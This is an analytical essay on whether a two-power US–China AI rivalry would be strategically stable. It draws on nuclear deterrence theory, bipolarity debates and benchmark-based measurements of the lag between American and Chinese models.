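# Would a Two-Power AI Rivalry between the United States and China Be Stable?

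## What "strategically stable" means

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither of two rivals has a strong reason to attack first or to build up quickly. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were both acquiring nuclear weapons, and later writers have applied it to missile defence, cyber weapons and artificial intelligence. Some theorists of international politics hold that a world with two great powers is more stable than a world with many. If they are right, a contest between the United States and China, which now lead the world in AI, may be less dangerous than it looks. Judging whether it is requires a clear definition of stability, and the nuclear strategists' vocabulary is still the most exact available.

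### Deterrence, and bombers on the ground

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by threatening consequences. With nuclear weapons the threat is retaliation, and in the 1950s many people assumed that deterrence would be automatic once both sides had the bomb. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed that assumption. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, distinguished between a first strike and a second strike. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the rival's forces before the rival can use them. A second strike is devastating retaliation by a state that has already absorbed such an attack. Only the ability to strike second deters, and the size of an arsenal before an attack is a poor measure of that ability. One commentator had written that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would be enough to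 hold off ten thousand Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were kept at ten separate places, in very strong shelters, the chance of any one surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million.

The American bomber force of the early 1950s came close to this. Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) puts the American stockpile in 1953 at 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet one at 120. Only aircraft could deliver them, and American bombers were to refuel and load at overseas bases, many within Soviet reach. The bombers parked close together to save space, near the fuel tanks and repair shops. Wohlstetter's team calculated that 120 bombs, each nearly three times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent to these bases. On paper, a side with a tenth of its rival's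 weapons could have destroyed most of the force meant to retaliate against it.

NSC-68, a US policy paper of 1950, warned that two large atomic arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war". President Eisenhower concluded that American bombers had to take off at the first sign of a Soviet attack, because a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off". But a rival that knows this also has a reason to launch early.

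The word "stable" entered the discussion around this time. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to spread it, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that it came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers when disturbed and an unstable one quickly falls apart. Wohlstetter's "delicate" meant unstable.

If a vulnerable rival may strike first out of fear, a country becomes safer when its rival's retaliatory force is harder to destroy. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, surprised senators by telling them he was pleased that the Soviets were developing invulnerable systems of their own. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) compared two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages. It added that weapons able to hurt a society but unable to hit its missiles were in one respect the better kind, since they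 gave neither side a temptation to go first. The benefit of mutual vulnerability was not obvious at the time. A panel that reported to Eisenhower in 1955 foresaw a period of "instability" in which each country could destroy the other whoever struck first, and advised staying out of it for as long as possible.

### Two kinds of stability, and how they come apart

A rivalry has crisis stability if neither side would gain by attacking first during the hours or days in which war seems possible. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described how this stability can fail. Each side fears that the other is about to strike and knows that the other has the same fear, which gives both a reason to strike first. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with Morton Halperin, opens with the complaint that the weapons of the day might hugely favour whichever side started the war.

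Arms-race stability concerns years. A rivalry has it if neither side gains security by building more or faster than the other.

A rivalry can have arms-race stability without crisis stability. Suppose two states each have a hundred bombers, ten to an airfield, and two bombers can destroy an airfield and every plane on it. Whichever side sends twenty bombers first destroys all hundred of its rival's and keeps eighty of its own. Parking another hundred bombers on the same ten airfields wouldn't help, since twenty attackers could still destroy them all. So neither side has a reason to build more of these bombers, but each has a very strong reason to strike first.

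Now suppose each state puts thirty missiles on submarines that nobody can find. An attacker who destroys every airfield still faces thirty missiles in reply, so striking first no longer gives an advantage. Then one side starts work on interceptors that will one day stop twenty of those missiles. Neither side gains by attacking this year, so a crisis would stay calm. But the other side has to add twenty missiles to be able to retaliate as strongly as before, and its rival will notice them, so an arms race begins.

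The security dilemma drives such a race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), defines it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This can happen even when no state is aggressive. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but any such navy could also seize Germany's colonies and merchant ships. The British, meanwhile, saw Germany's fleet as useful only for attack. Jervis thought they were partly right about the German fleet but failed to see how their own navy affected Germany.

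Jervis also asked when the dilemma is severe, and he separated two questions that match the two kinds of stability. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar that the rival spends on attack. The second is whether it is better to strike with existing forces or to wait and absorb the blow. The first answer largely decides whether a race dies down. If one side adds ten missiles and each reply need only be half as large as the step that provoked it, the additions run ten, five, two and a half, and the total never passes twenty. If each reply has to be one and a half times as large, the additions run ten, fifteen, twenty-two and a half, and the total grows without limit. Wohlstetter had already found the defender at a disadvantage when he looked at spreading bombers over more bases, because an extra base cost the defender far more than an extra bomb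 cost the attacker.

Beliefs matter here as much as facts. In 1914, Jervis writes, the continental powers thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain a lead the other could not overcome. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong within months, but the belief had already helped start the war. In any later test, a side "gains by attacking first" if its leaders think it does.

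### Choosing a definition

The literature has not settled how broadly to define strategic stability. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describes three uses of the term. The narrowest covers incentives to use nuclear weapons first and to build up a nuclear force. A broader one means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest means peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Acton prefers a still narrower definition, under which a relationship is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

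His reason is that the same fear causes both crisis instability and arms-race instability, over different lengths of time. A frightened state may fire within minutes, or raise its alert level within days, as China did in October 1969 when Defence Minister Lin Biao expected a Soviet nuclear attack. Within months, it may move weapons it already has. Acton thinks that news of an American first-strike study helped to push Khrushchev into sending missiles to Cuba. Over years, it builds new weapons. The example of the invented airfields needs correcting on this point. A state in that position has no reason to buy more of the same bombers, but it has every reason to buy something that can hide, and the United States did go on to build missile submarines.

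Acton's definition is too narrow for AI, though. Companies train models to sell them, governments want them for many purposes, and a state could race hard without any particular fear of a nuclear strike. The broader definition above, in which neither side gains security by building more or faster, covers that case. In *AI and Strategic Stability*, a Stanford seminar on American–Chinese competition, Freymann (2026) calls a relationship stable when "neither side thinks it can improve its strategic outcome by striking first". That definition covers only crisis stability. It is a good test, but a rivalry could pass it while both sides cut corners to stay ahead.

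Critics have a more basic complaint, which is that wars come from politics and the arrangement of weapons explains little. Wohlstetter himself was saying so by 1988. Acton agrees and replies that nobody claimed otherwise, but that if relations break down for whatever reason, it is still much better that neither side feels pressure to shoot first. This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from a finding of stability. Two states can pass every test and still go to war over Taiwan or something unforeseen. Acton also warns that Cold War analysts modelled what they could count, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy, and left out panic, bad advice and misreading.

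Governments have not always wanted stability. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, he advised Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 to plan for a few nuclear detonations to frighten Moscow into backing down. In the same period he was writing about how to make nuclear war less likely. The United States had promised to defend distant allies against larger armies, and a threat to escalate helped it keep that promise in a way that a perfect standoff would not have. Washington and Beijing may not both want stability today.

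### The AI rivalry in a few facts

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and most are in the United States (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (such as DeepSeek and Alibaba). These companies depend on compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models.

This arrangement has no close parallel in nuclear history. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, two scholars in Shanghai, point out in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025; roughly, "The impact of America's AI armament on China–US strategic stability") that governments, or bodies that depended on them, controlled nuclear weapons from the start. In AI, they write, private firms such as Nvidia in chips and OpenAI in language models hold a lead that state institutions cannot match. Each "side" in the rivalry is therefore a government together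 with companies that it only partly controls.

The nuclear terms still apply to AI if they are defined more broadly. "Building up" can mean training stronger models, buying compute or putting AI into weapons. "Attacking first" can mean a nuclear strike that AI has made more likely to succeed, or a cyberattack or sabotage against the rival's AI itself. Ding and Jiang apply both kinds of stability to military uses of AI. If AI helps American sensors find China's missile bases and submarines, China's second-strike capability weakens and the temptation to strike first grows. If neither side can tell what the other's military software does, each is likely to overestimate it and build more than it needs. Ding and Jiang treat the United States as the source of instability throughout, and they recommend that China greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces. Washington would see that buildup as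 a threat, which would recreate the security dilemma.

### What the presidents mean by it

Diplomats now use "strategic stability" in a different sense. When Xi Jinping received Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he defined "constructive strategic stability" in four parts, which Xinhua's *New vision charts course for China, U.S. to get along* lists as cooperation as the mainstay, moderate competition, manageable differences and the promise of peace. Global Times' *Steering constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability forward on steady, sustained course* (2026) explains each part in more detail, in terms of dialogue, trade and exchanges between peoples. Neither explanation mentions first strikes or the size of arsenals. On 26 September, during Xi's return visit to Washington, the phrase appeared again in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to build a constructive relationship of strategic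 stability* (2026), this time with "respect, fairness and reciprocity" added.

This is the broadest of the three uses that Acton collected, and the preference for it has a history. He reported in 2013 that many Chinese writers regarded balance and symmetry as part of the concept and doubted that it could apply directly to two countries of such unequal power. In July 2026, an opinion piece in the Chinese state weekly Beijing Review addressed this difference in meaning under the headline *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning*.

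A relationship can be stable in one sense but not the other. Leaders can be on excellent terms while each country's forces are vulnerable to a disarming attack. Bitter enemies can be stable in the analyst's sense, as Washington and Moscow arguably were for much of the later Cold War. From here on, "strategic stability" without quotation marks has the analyst's meaning.

### The tests, in order

The claim on trial is that two AI powers would be steadier than many, so the theorists' reasons for it come first. After that, an analyst would need to ask:

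1. How large is the lead of one side over the other, and how fast does it change?
2. What level of AI would be decisive, in the sense of letting one state impose its will on the other?
3. Does either side gain by striking first? This depends on whether AI offers any equivalent of the second strike, whether threats of sabotage could do the same work, and whether an accident could pass for an attack.
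4. Does either side gain by racing?
5. How much can each side find out about what the other is building?
6. Can the two agree on restraint and keep to it, and what have they agreed so far?

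## The argument that two powers are steadier than many

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument that a world with two great powers is steadier than one with many. He set it out in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and developed it into a general theory in a 1979 book. The theory, called structural realism or neorealism, holds that the number of great powers and the lack of a world government largely explain how states behave. With no higher authority to protect them, states have to protect themselves, whatever their form of government and however modest their aims. How dangerous this becomes depends on the number of strong states. Theorists call a system bipolar if two states are far stronger than all others, and multipolar if it has three or more great powers.

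### Why fewer powers might mean fewer wars

Waltz begins by arguing that when five great powers have similar strength, none is safe alone, so each needs allies and has to shape its strategy to keep them. His example in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) is 1914. Germany had to back Austria-Hungary, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. Russia had to back France, because a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia too. Any of these countries could drag its partners into war, and its partners could not restrain it.

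Two dominant powers don't have this problem. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States refused to support them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because they depended on American protection far more than it depended on them. Each superpower kept up with the other mainly by building up its own arms and economy, which theorists call internal balancing. Waltz (2000) adds that this makes strength easier to judge. With many powers, a government has to estimate the strength of several states and guess how well each coalition will hold together.

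Two powers also know who threatens them and who has to respond. With several powers, each can hope that another will deal with the danger, a habit known as buck-passing. The Norwegian political scientist Øystein Tunsjø writes in The National Interest's *Another Long Peace?* that Britain, France and the Soviet Union all hoped in the 1930s that somebody else would stop Hitler. Neville Chamberlain could describe the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel in a faraway country. Waltz points out that President Truman could not say the same about Korea in 1950, because nobody else was strong enough to resist if the United States did not.

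Finally, a power with only one serious rival watches it closely, easily sees any gain by the rival as its own loss, and so reacts promptly. Communist guerrillas in Greece led to the Truman Doctrine, an American promise of help to threatened governments. The Soviet grip on Eastern Europe led to the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance, and Moscow answered with the Cominform and the Warsaw Pact. Waltz thought these crises were a good sign, because a crisis means that one state is resisting a change that another wants. He worried more about rivals whose interests clash without any crisis.

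Waltz admitted that two powers watching each other closely will often overreact. Posen, another American political scientist, calls bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction", a phrase that Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) repeats. Waltz still preferred overreaction to the miscalculation he expected among many powers. He wrote that overreaction leads at worst to unnecessary arms spending and possibly some limited wars, while miscalculation can let events escalate into war between the great powers.

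Waltz claimed only that two powers would be less likely to fight a major war, not that they would enjoy arms-race stability. He expected them to compete hard and build too much. If his theory applies to AI, it predicts a race between the United States and China. Whether that race is tolerable depends on whether overreaction still wastes only money, as building too many tanks does. A government or company that rushes out an AI system it cannot control may do damage that money cannot repair.

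### The opposite case

In the same year as Waltz's article, Karl Deutsch and David Singer (1964) argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that more powers make for more stability. They also used a stricter definition of stability, under which a system must avoid large-scale war, keep its essential features, have most of its members survive, and not let any single nation become dominant. A two-power world in which one side won the AI race and then dictated terms would fail this definition, even if there were no fighting.

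The political scientist Frank Wayman summarises their two reasons in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). First, a system with more powers has more relationships between them. Two powers have only one, and if it turns hostile, the whole system is hostile. Five powers have ten, and an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another, so implacable hatred is less likely to develop. Second, a state with several powers to watch can give less attention to each, which makes a runaway arms race between any two of them less likely.

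Divided attention calms an arms race only if some of the relationships are friendly, so the point about attention depends on cross-cutting ties. An invented example shows why. Suppose a state adds fifteen missiles for every ten its only rival adds, as in the earlier example of a race without end. In a world of five powers, the same state might give each of the others a quarter of its attention. It would then answer ten new missiles with fewer than four, and a quarrel between two of the five would soon die down. But if all five are hostile to one another and each adds ten, every state faces forty new missiles. Its full reply would be sixty, and a quarter of that is fifteen, the same as in the two-power race.

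Wayman thought the two sides were partly talking about different things. Waltz was counting strong states, while Deutsch and Singer were asking whether states had sorted themselves into two hostile blocs. The number of strong states and the tightness of blocs can vary independently. In the Second World War, Europe had several great powers but two blocs. In the early 1950s it had two dominant powers and two tight blocs, and by the early 1970s the same two powers remained dominant but the ties around them had loosened. Using data on wars between 1816 and 1965, Wayman found that wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states. Tight blocs went with more war in the twentieth century but not in the nineteenth. These are correlations, and two superpowers of the Cold War kind appear only at the end of his data. Still, they suggest a reasonable synthesis, in which the safest arrangement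 is two dominant powers without two rigid blocs.

### One rival to beat

Dale Copeland, an American political scientist and a realist himself, objected to this argument in the 1990s. He argued that major wars are started by strong military powers that expect to decline. Such a state may launch a preventive strike, an attack made now for fear that the rival will be stronger later. Copeland argued that this temptation is greater when there are only two powers.

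Suppose a declining state has a strength of 100 and faces two rivals with 80 each, and that defeating one of them would cost it 60. It would be left with 40, facing an untouched rival twice as strong, so it has good reason to accept its decline instead. If there were no third state, the winner would still have only 40, but it would have no rival left to fear. A declining state among many powers therefore needs a large lead before war makes sense, while one with a single rival can consider war when the two are merely level, or even when it is slightly behind.

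Copeland could also cite three rivalries that he treated as bipolar and that ended in major war: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century. Wayman, however, classifies the Greek case as multipolar, because both Athens and Sparta relied on coalitions for their security. Corcyra's quarrel with Corinth pulled them into war much as Austria's quarrel with Serbia pulled in Germany. The historical evidence therefore depends partly on how each case is classified. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a sceptical review of the debate from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also counts the eighteenth-century rivalry between Britain and France as bipolar, and those two countries fought repeatedly.

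Copeland's objection assumes that a winner can end up with something worth having. If the loser can destroy the winner's cities, it matters little that the winner has no third state to worry about. The objection is therefore weak while both powers' nuclear forces are secure, but it would become strong again if anything made those forces insecure.

### The Cold War as evidence

Waltz's main evidence is the Cold War, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis called "the long peace". Jack Levy writes in *War and Peace* that over the past five centuries there was on average one war between great powers every decade. Since 1945 there has arguably been none, the longest such peace in 500 years.

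If great-power wars had kept occurring at random at the five-century average of one a decade, the chance of none in the roughly forty-five years of the Cold War would be about one in ninety. But Levy also says that such wars had become much less frequent, with only three in the twentieth century. At three per century, the chance of none during the Cold War rises to about one in four. That rate favors luck as an explanation because it includes the peaceful Cold War years. Even so, the long peace may need less explanation than the five-century average suggests.

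To the extent that the Cold War peace needs explaining, nuclear weapons can explain much of it. Waltz himself conceded this in 1988. He found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the peace, and thought that in earlier times one of the superpowers' crises might well have led to war between them. He called nuclear weapons the "other great force for peace" and put the probability of major war between states that have them close to zero.

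Separating the effects of a two-power system and nuclear weapons would take cases that had only one of them. Two-power rivalries without nuclear weapons are few and disputed, and in the cases that Copeland and the Stimson Center offer, the rivals fought wars. After the Soviet collapse, there were nuclear weapons but no two-power system, and the great powers stayed at peace. This evidence is also ambiguous, because for much of that time the United States was too far ahead for anyone to challenge, which some theorists think is the most peaceful arrangement. But the comparison suggests that nuclear weapons are the more important cause of peace.

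The early Cold War supports the same conclusion. By 1950 the world had two dominant powers that watched each other constantly, yet American bombers sat on crowded bases within Soviet reach. Having only two great powers did not make those bombers safe. The incentive to strike first fell with the move to forces that could survive an attack.

Part of Waltz's argument holds. Suez and Korea are good evidence that two dominant powers can discipline their allies and that neither waits for someone else to act. These advantages over 1914 and 1938 make two nuclear powers less likely to stumble into a crisis that neither wanted. But they give little indication of what happens once a crisis has begun.

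### Whether the United States and China resemble the old pair

The theory applies today only if the world has two great powers, and scholars disagree about whether it does. Lind tried to settle the question by taking the states that most historians count as great powers between 1820 and 1990, measuring their strength relative to the leading state of the time, and using the results as a threshold. The threshold is low, since great powers often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's output. The Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of American GDP. Only the United States and China meet the threshold today. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but not strong enough armed forces, and Russia and India fall well short on military spending.

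Tunsjø reaches the same answer by looking at the gap between the top two powers and the rest. In 2018 China's economy was about five times the size of India's and ten times the size of Russia's. He thinks the distribution of power roughly resembles that of 1950, when Britain had fallen far behind the two superpowers. He adds that most historical analogies for today's rivalry come from multipolar times. For example, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison found that twelve of sixteen contests between a rising and a ruling power ended in war. According to Tunsjø, those twelve took place in multipolar systems, while the American–Soviet contest ended without war.

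Some sceptics, such as Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, hold that the United States still has no equal in power. Others, writing for the Stimson Center, see "unbalanced multipolarity", with two states in front and a growing number of capable middle powers behind them. They agree that research finds more wars in multipolar periods, but say the extra wars tend to be civil wars and small conflicts. They also warn that treating China as a second Soviet Union, and building a bloc against it, could raise the risk of a clash, which fits Wayman's finding about tight blocs.

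Much of the dispute comes from the choice of measure. According to Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, Lind's figures put China's output at 133 percent of the American level after correcting for prices, and at 42 percent after a further correction for output per head. Without either correction, it was 71 percent in 2020. An analyst can therefore use accurate figures to make China look stronger than the United States or less than half as strong. Toft also notes that Lind's method does not handle technology well. That is a serious gap here, because a third state could hold something essential in AI even if two states far exceeded the rest in GDP, and a state could lead in AI without leading in GDP.

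Suppose, though, that the United States and China are the only two great powers. Three things still distinguish them from the old pair.

Geography is one difference from the Cold War. American and Soviet armies faced each other on land in Europe, where any battle threatened to become a general war. American and Chinese forces meet mainly at sea. Tunsjø thinks the water between them may prevent a third world war but makes a limited war over the sea lanes of East Asia more likely, since leaders may believe they can keep a naval clash small. Waltz considered limited wars a tolerable drawback of a two-power world. They look less tolerable if the states fighting them are also deciding how much to trust AI systems to detect attacks and choose targets.

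Waltz also thought it helped that the American and Soviet economies had almost nothing to do with each other, since this left fewer occasions for dispute. The United States and China trade heavily and compete in the same markets, so by his reasoning they have more to quarrel about, though many people regard trade as a force for peace.

The third is that the two sides are unequal in different ways. Cliff Kupchan's *Bipolarity is Back* (2022), first published in the Washington Quarterly, puts Chinese defence spending in 2020 at 32 percent of American spending and China's nuclear arsenal at roughly 350 warheads, against 3,750 for the United States. In research and development, China had reached 84 percent of the American level by 2019, up from 47 percent in 2010. Kupchan concludes that the contest will be mostly economic and will result in a "Cold Peace". He thinks a war over Taiwan is unlikely,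 partly because each side now recognises the other as its only real rival.

His conclusion depends heavily on nuclear weapons, though. He assumes that China has a secure second-strike capability and that leaders on both sides will be rational about the risks. If the two countries compete in research and industry, they will also be competing in AI, which is both the main commercial technology and a military one. A peace that depends on keeping the rivalry out of the military realm is therefore less reassuring.

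The steadiness that Waltz described belongs to a settled two-power system. Toft argues that the shift from one system to another disrupts alliances and old patterns of conflict, and that these effects typically take about a decade to work through. He dates the present shift to the late 2010s, so even if Waltz is right, the full benefit has probably not arrived yet.

### What has to be true for the argument to hold

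Waltz wrote about states that competed with factories, armies and missiles, and his argument depends on features of that competition that he had little reason to question. If AI competition lacks those features, two rivals would still have the single-minded hostility that worried Deutsch and Singer and the single opponent that worried Copeland, but much less would restrain them. Four conditions matter most, and an analyst can check each one.

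The argument that two powers are steadier than many depends on each side being able to measure the other's power. Two states judge each other better than five do only if analysts can count what makes a state strong, such as bombers or steel. For AI, it is not obvious what to count. Washington could believe it is a year ahead while Beijing believes the two are level, and the absence of a third power would not make either estimate correct.

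Prompt reactions keep a balance only if they take effect before the balance has moved, so power must shift slowly. In the early 1990s the American economy was about fifteen times the size of China's, by Tunsjø's figures, and China took until about 2018 to reach 65 percent of it. Governments had a quarter of a century to notice and adjust. For AI, the relevant comparison is between how long a lead takes to open or close and how long the other side needs to respond, for instance by building a data centre. The faster a state expects to fall behind, the more it resembles the declining power Copeland describes.

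The argument requires that neither side be able to disarm the other. Waltz distinguished between relative and absolute weapons. Conventional arms are relative because a country's safety depends on how its forces compare with its rivals', so every country has to keep comparing. In his account, nuclear arms are absolute because a state that can retaliate after any attack has enough, and more warheads add nothing. He thought only domestic politics could explain the superpowers' enormous arsenals. It is still unknown whether AI could threaten the nuclear forces that now provide this security, and whether there is a level of AI at which a state can safely stop. If every improvement is worth having and no amount is enough, AI is a relative weapon and the race has no natural end.

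Finally, each side's moves must be visible to the other. Kupchan prefers internal balancing to alliances because it is more predictable and transparent. This is true of shipyards and missile fields, which satellites can photograph, but a company may train a stronger AI model with no outward sign except higher electricity use. A rival that watches constantly but sees little will tend to assume the worst, and the close attention that Waltz expected to steady the two powers would instead push both to build more.

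## Measuring the lead and how fast it moves

To judge whether the world has two AI powers, an analyst has to measure how far apart the United States and China are and how far both are ahead of everyone else. The most convenient measure is how well released models do on tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many such tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

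American companies built every model that led this index from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The distance to third countries is less clear. AI scores did not drop as steeply after the second country as GDP does, at least in the spring of 2025. When the French company Mistral released a model that May, it scored about 135. Alibaba's best model had 139 and OpenAI's had 147, so the French model was closer to the Chinese one than the Chinese one was to the American. The margins of error are wide and this is only one French model, but the comparison suggests that the two-power description fits AI less well than it fits GDP. Counts of models support the description better. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's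 annual AI Index, which lists 50 models from the United States and 30 from China.

### Turning scores into months

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), describes the usual way to measure a lag in months, which is to take a new model's score and count the time since a leading model first reached it. This lag can stay short while the leaders jump ahead, because it measures only how long ago they were where the follower is now. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a model that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was nine points higher on the same index.

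The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a more careful version, borrowed from school examinations, that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI (2026) used this method to give 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten. DeepSeek's model was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

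On DeepSeek's own tests, however, V4 Pro was about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some were private, so no developer could have trained a model on those questions. The gap was small on mathematics contests, with V4 Pro scoring 97 percent on one and GPT-5.5 scoring 100. But on a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, likewise found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

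CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The same article reports that CAISI sees the gap widening, while an index by Artificial Analysis, a private firm, shows the gap holding steady. The private tests still make CAISI's estimate of eight months more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two. But a government that trusted DeepSeek's figures would think the race was nearly level while Washington thought it was comfortably ahead.

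Gaps in percent are best ignored. Stanford put the gap at 2.7 percent in April 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave index scores of 65 for the American Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts the Chinese model 28 percent behind. These percentages depend on where a scale puts its zero. If Epoch added a thousand points to every score, a gap of eight points would shrink from 5 percent to less than 1 without any model getting better or worse.

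Epoch counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks, but these did not move the lead from one country to the other. No Chinese model led Epoch's index before 2026, so every change up to then was between American models. From late 2024 to April 2025, for example, the record in Epoch's data on reasoning models passed from OpenAI to Google and back. Chinese models were still well short of the top in the spring of 2026. The changes do reflect real competition between companies, which may push them to hurry.

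### Open and closed is a different comparison

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so writers often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States.

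Since January 2026, the gap between open and closed models has averaged four months, or eight index points, according to Epoch AI (2026). But some open models are American, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The gap would overstate the American lead if China's best model were closed, and understate it if the best open model were American.

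Epoch's two measures of the lead, eight points and four months, also don't match. The leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points are worth nearly seven months. Part of the difference comes from the matching method. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored 151.6, a mark that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The four-month figure is based on when the follower matches an old model, while the leader is already selling a new one.

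Cyber skills matter more for military purposes than most other AI skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the gap in these skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It found the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, one of two Chinese models tested, did as well as the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On simulated attacks against whole company networks, it did only as well as a model nearly seven months older. AISI warned that the result supports no conclusions about other skills, and that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

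Soon afterwards, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a partial answer by reporting a joint test of a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. When asked to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open–closed gap on cyber at six to seven months. The gap may have widened slightly since AISI's test, or the difference may only reflect different tasks.

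A model's lag can also depend on which skills are measured. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months, but similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026, a lag of four months.

### What a constant lag means

Even if the lag never changes, the difference in ability can grow. A good way to see this is to measure ability by task length: the longest job, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes about half the time. If task length keeps doubling at a steady pace in both countries, the gap is

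gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the best American model can do a 16-hour task and China lags by four months, so the best Chinese model can do what the best American model could do four months ago. If task length doubles every seven months, the Chinese model can do a task of about 11 hours, and the American lead is a factor of 1.5. If it doubles every four months, the Chinese model can do an 8-hour task, and the lead is a factor of 2. If it doubles every month, the Chinese model can do a one-hour task, and the lead is a factor of 16.

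| Task length doubles every | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

When progress is slow, it hardly matters whether the true lag is four months or eight. If progress were very fast, a four-month lag would mean a factor of 16 and an eight-month lag a factor of 256, so estimates that are good enough now would become useless when a government most wanted them.

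The calculation assumes that both countries progress at the same speed. If the leader's models start doing much of the work of building better models, the leader may speed up first, which would lengthen the lag. The calculation does not measure power, because a model that can do jobs twice as long does not make an army twice as strong. It also does not show how large a gap would be decisive.

### What test scores leave out

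All these lags compare models that companies have released. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and they may hold some back. If American companies kept their best model in-house for six months and Chinese companies for one, a lag of eight months between released models would mean a real lag of 13. If the holding times were the other way round, the real lag would be three months. Epoch's list includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but without an overall score. Outsiders mostly have to guess what companies have not released, although intelligence services may know more.

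**Compute** is a better guide to what a country can do next than to what it has done. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, by the American company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, some thirty times fewer. It marks both estimates as speculative. More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. GPT-5, for example, scored higher than Grok 4 with an estimated eighth of the training compute. But compute also limits how many copies of a model a country can run, which may matter more than a few points on a test. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, it would have ten times as much AI labour.

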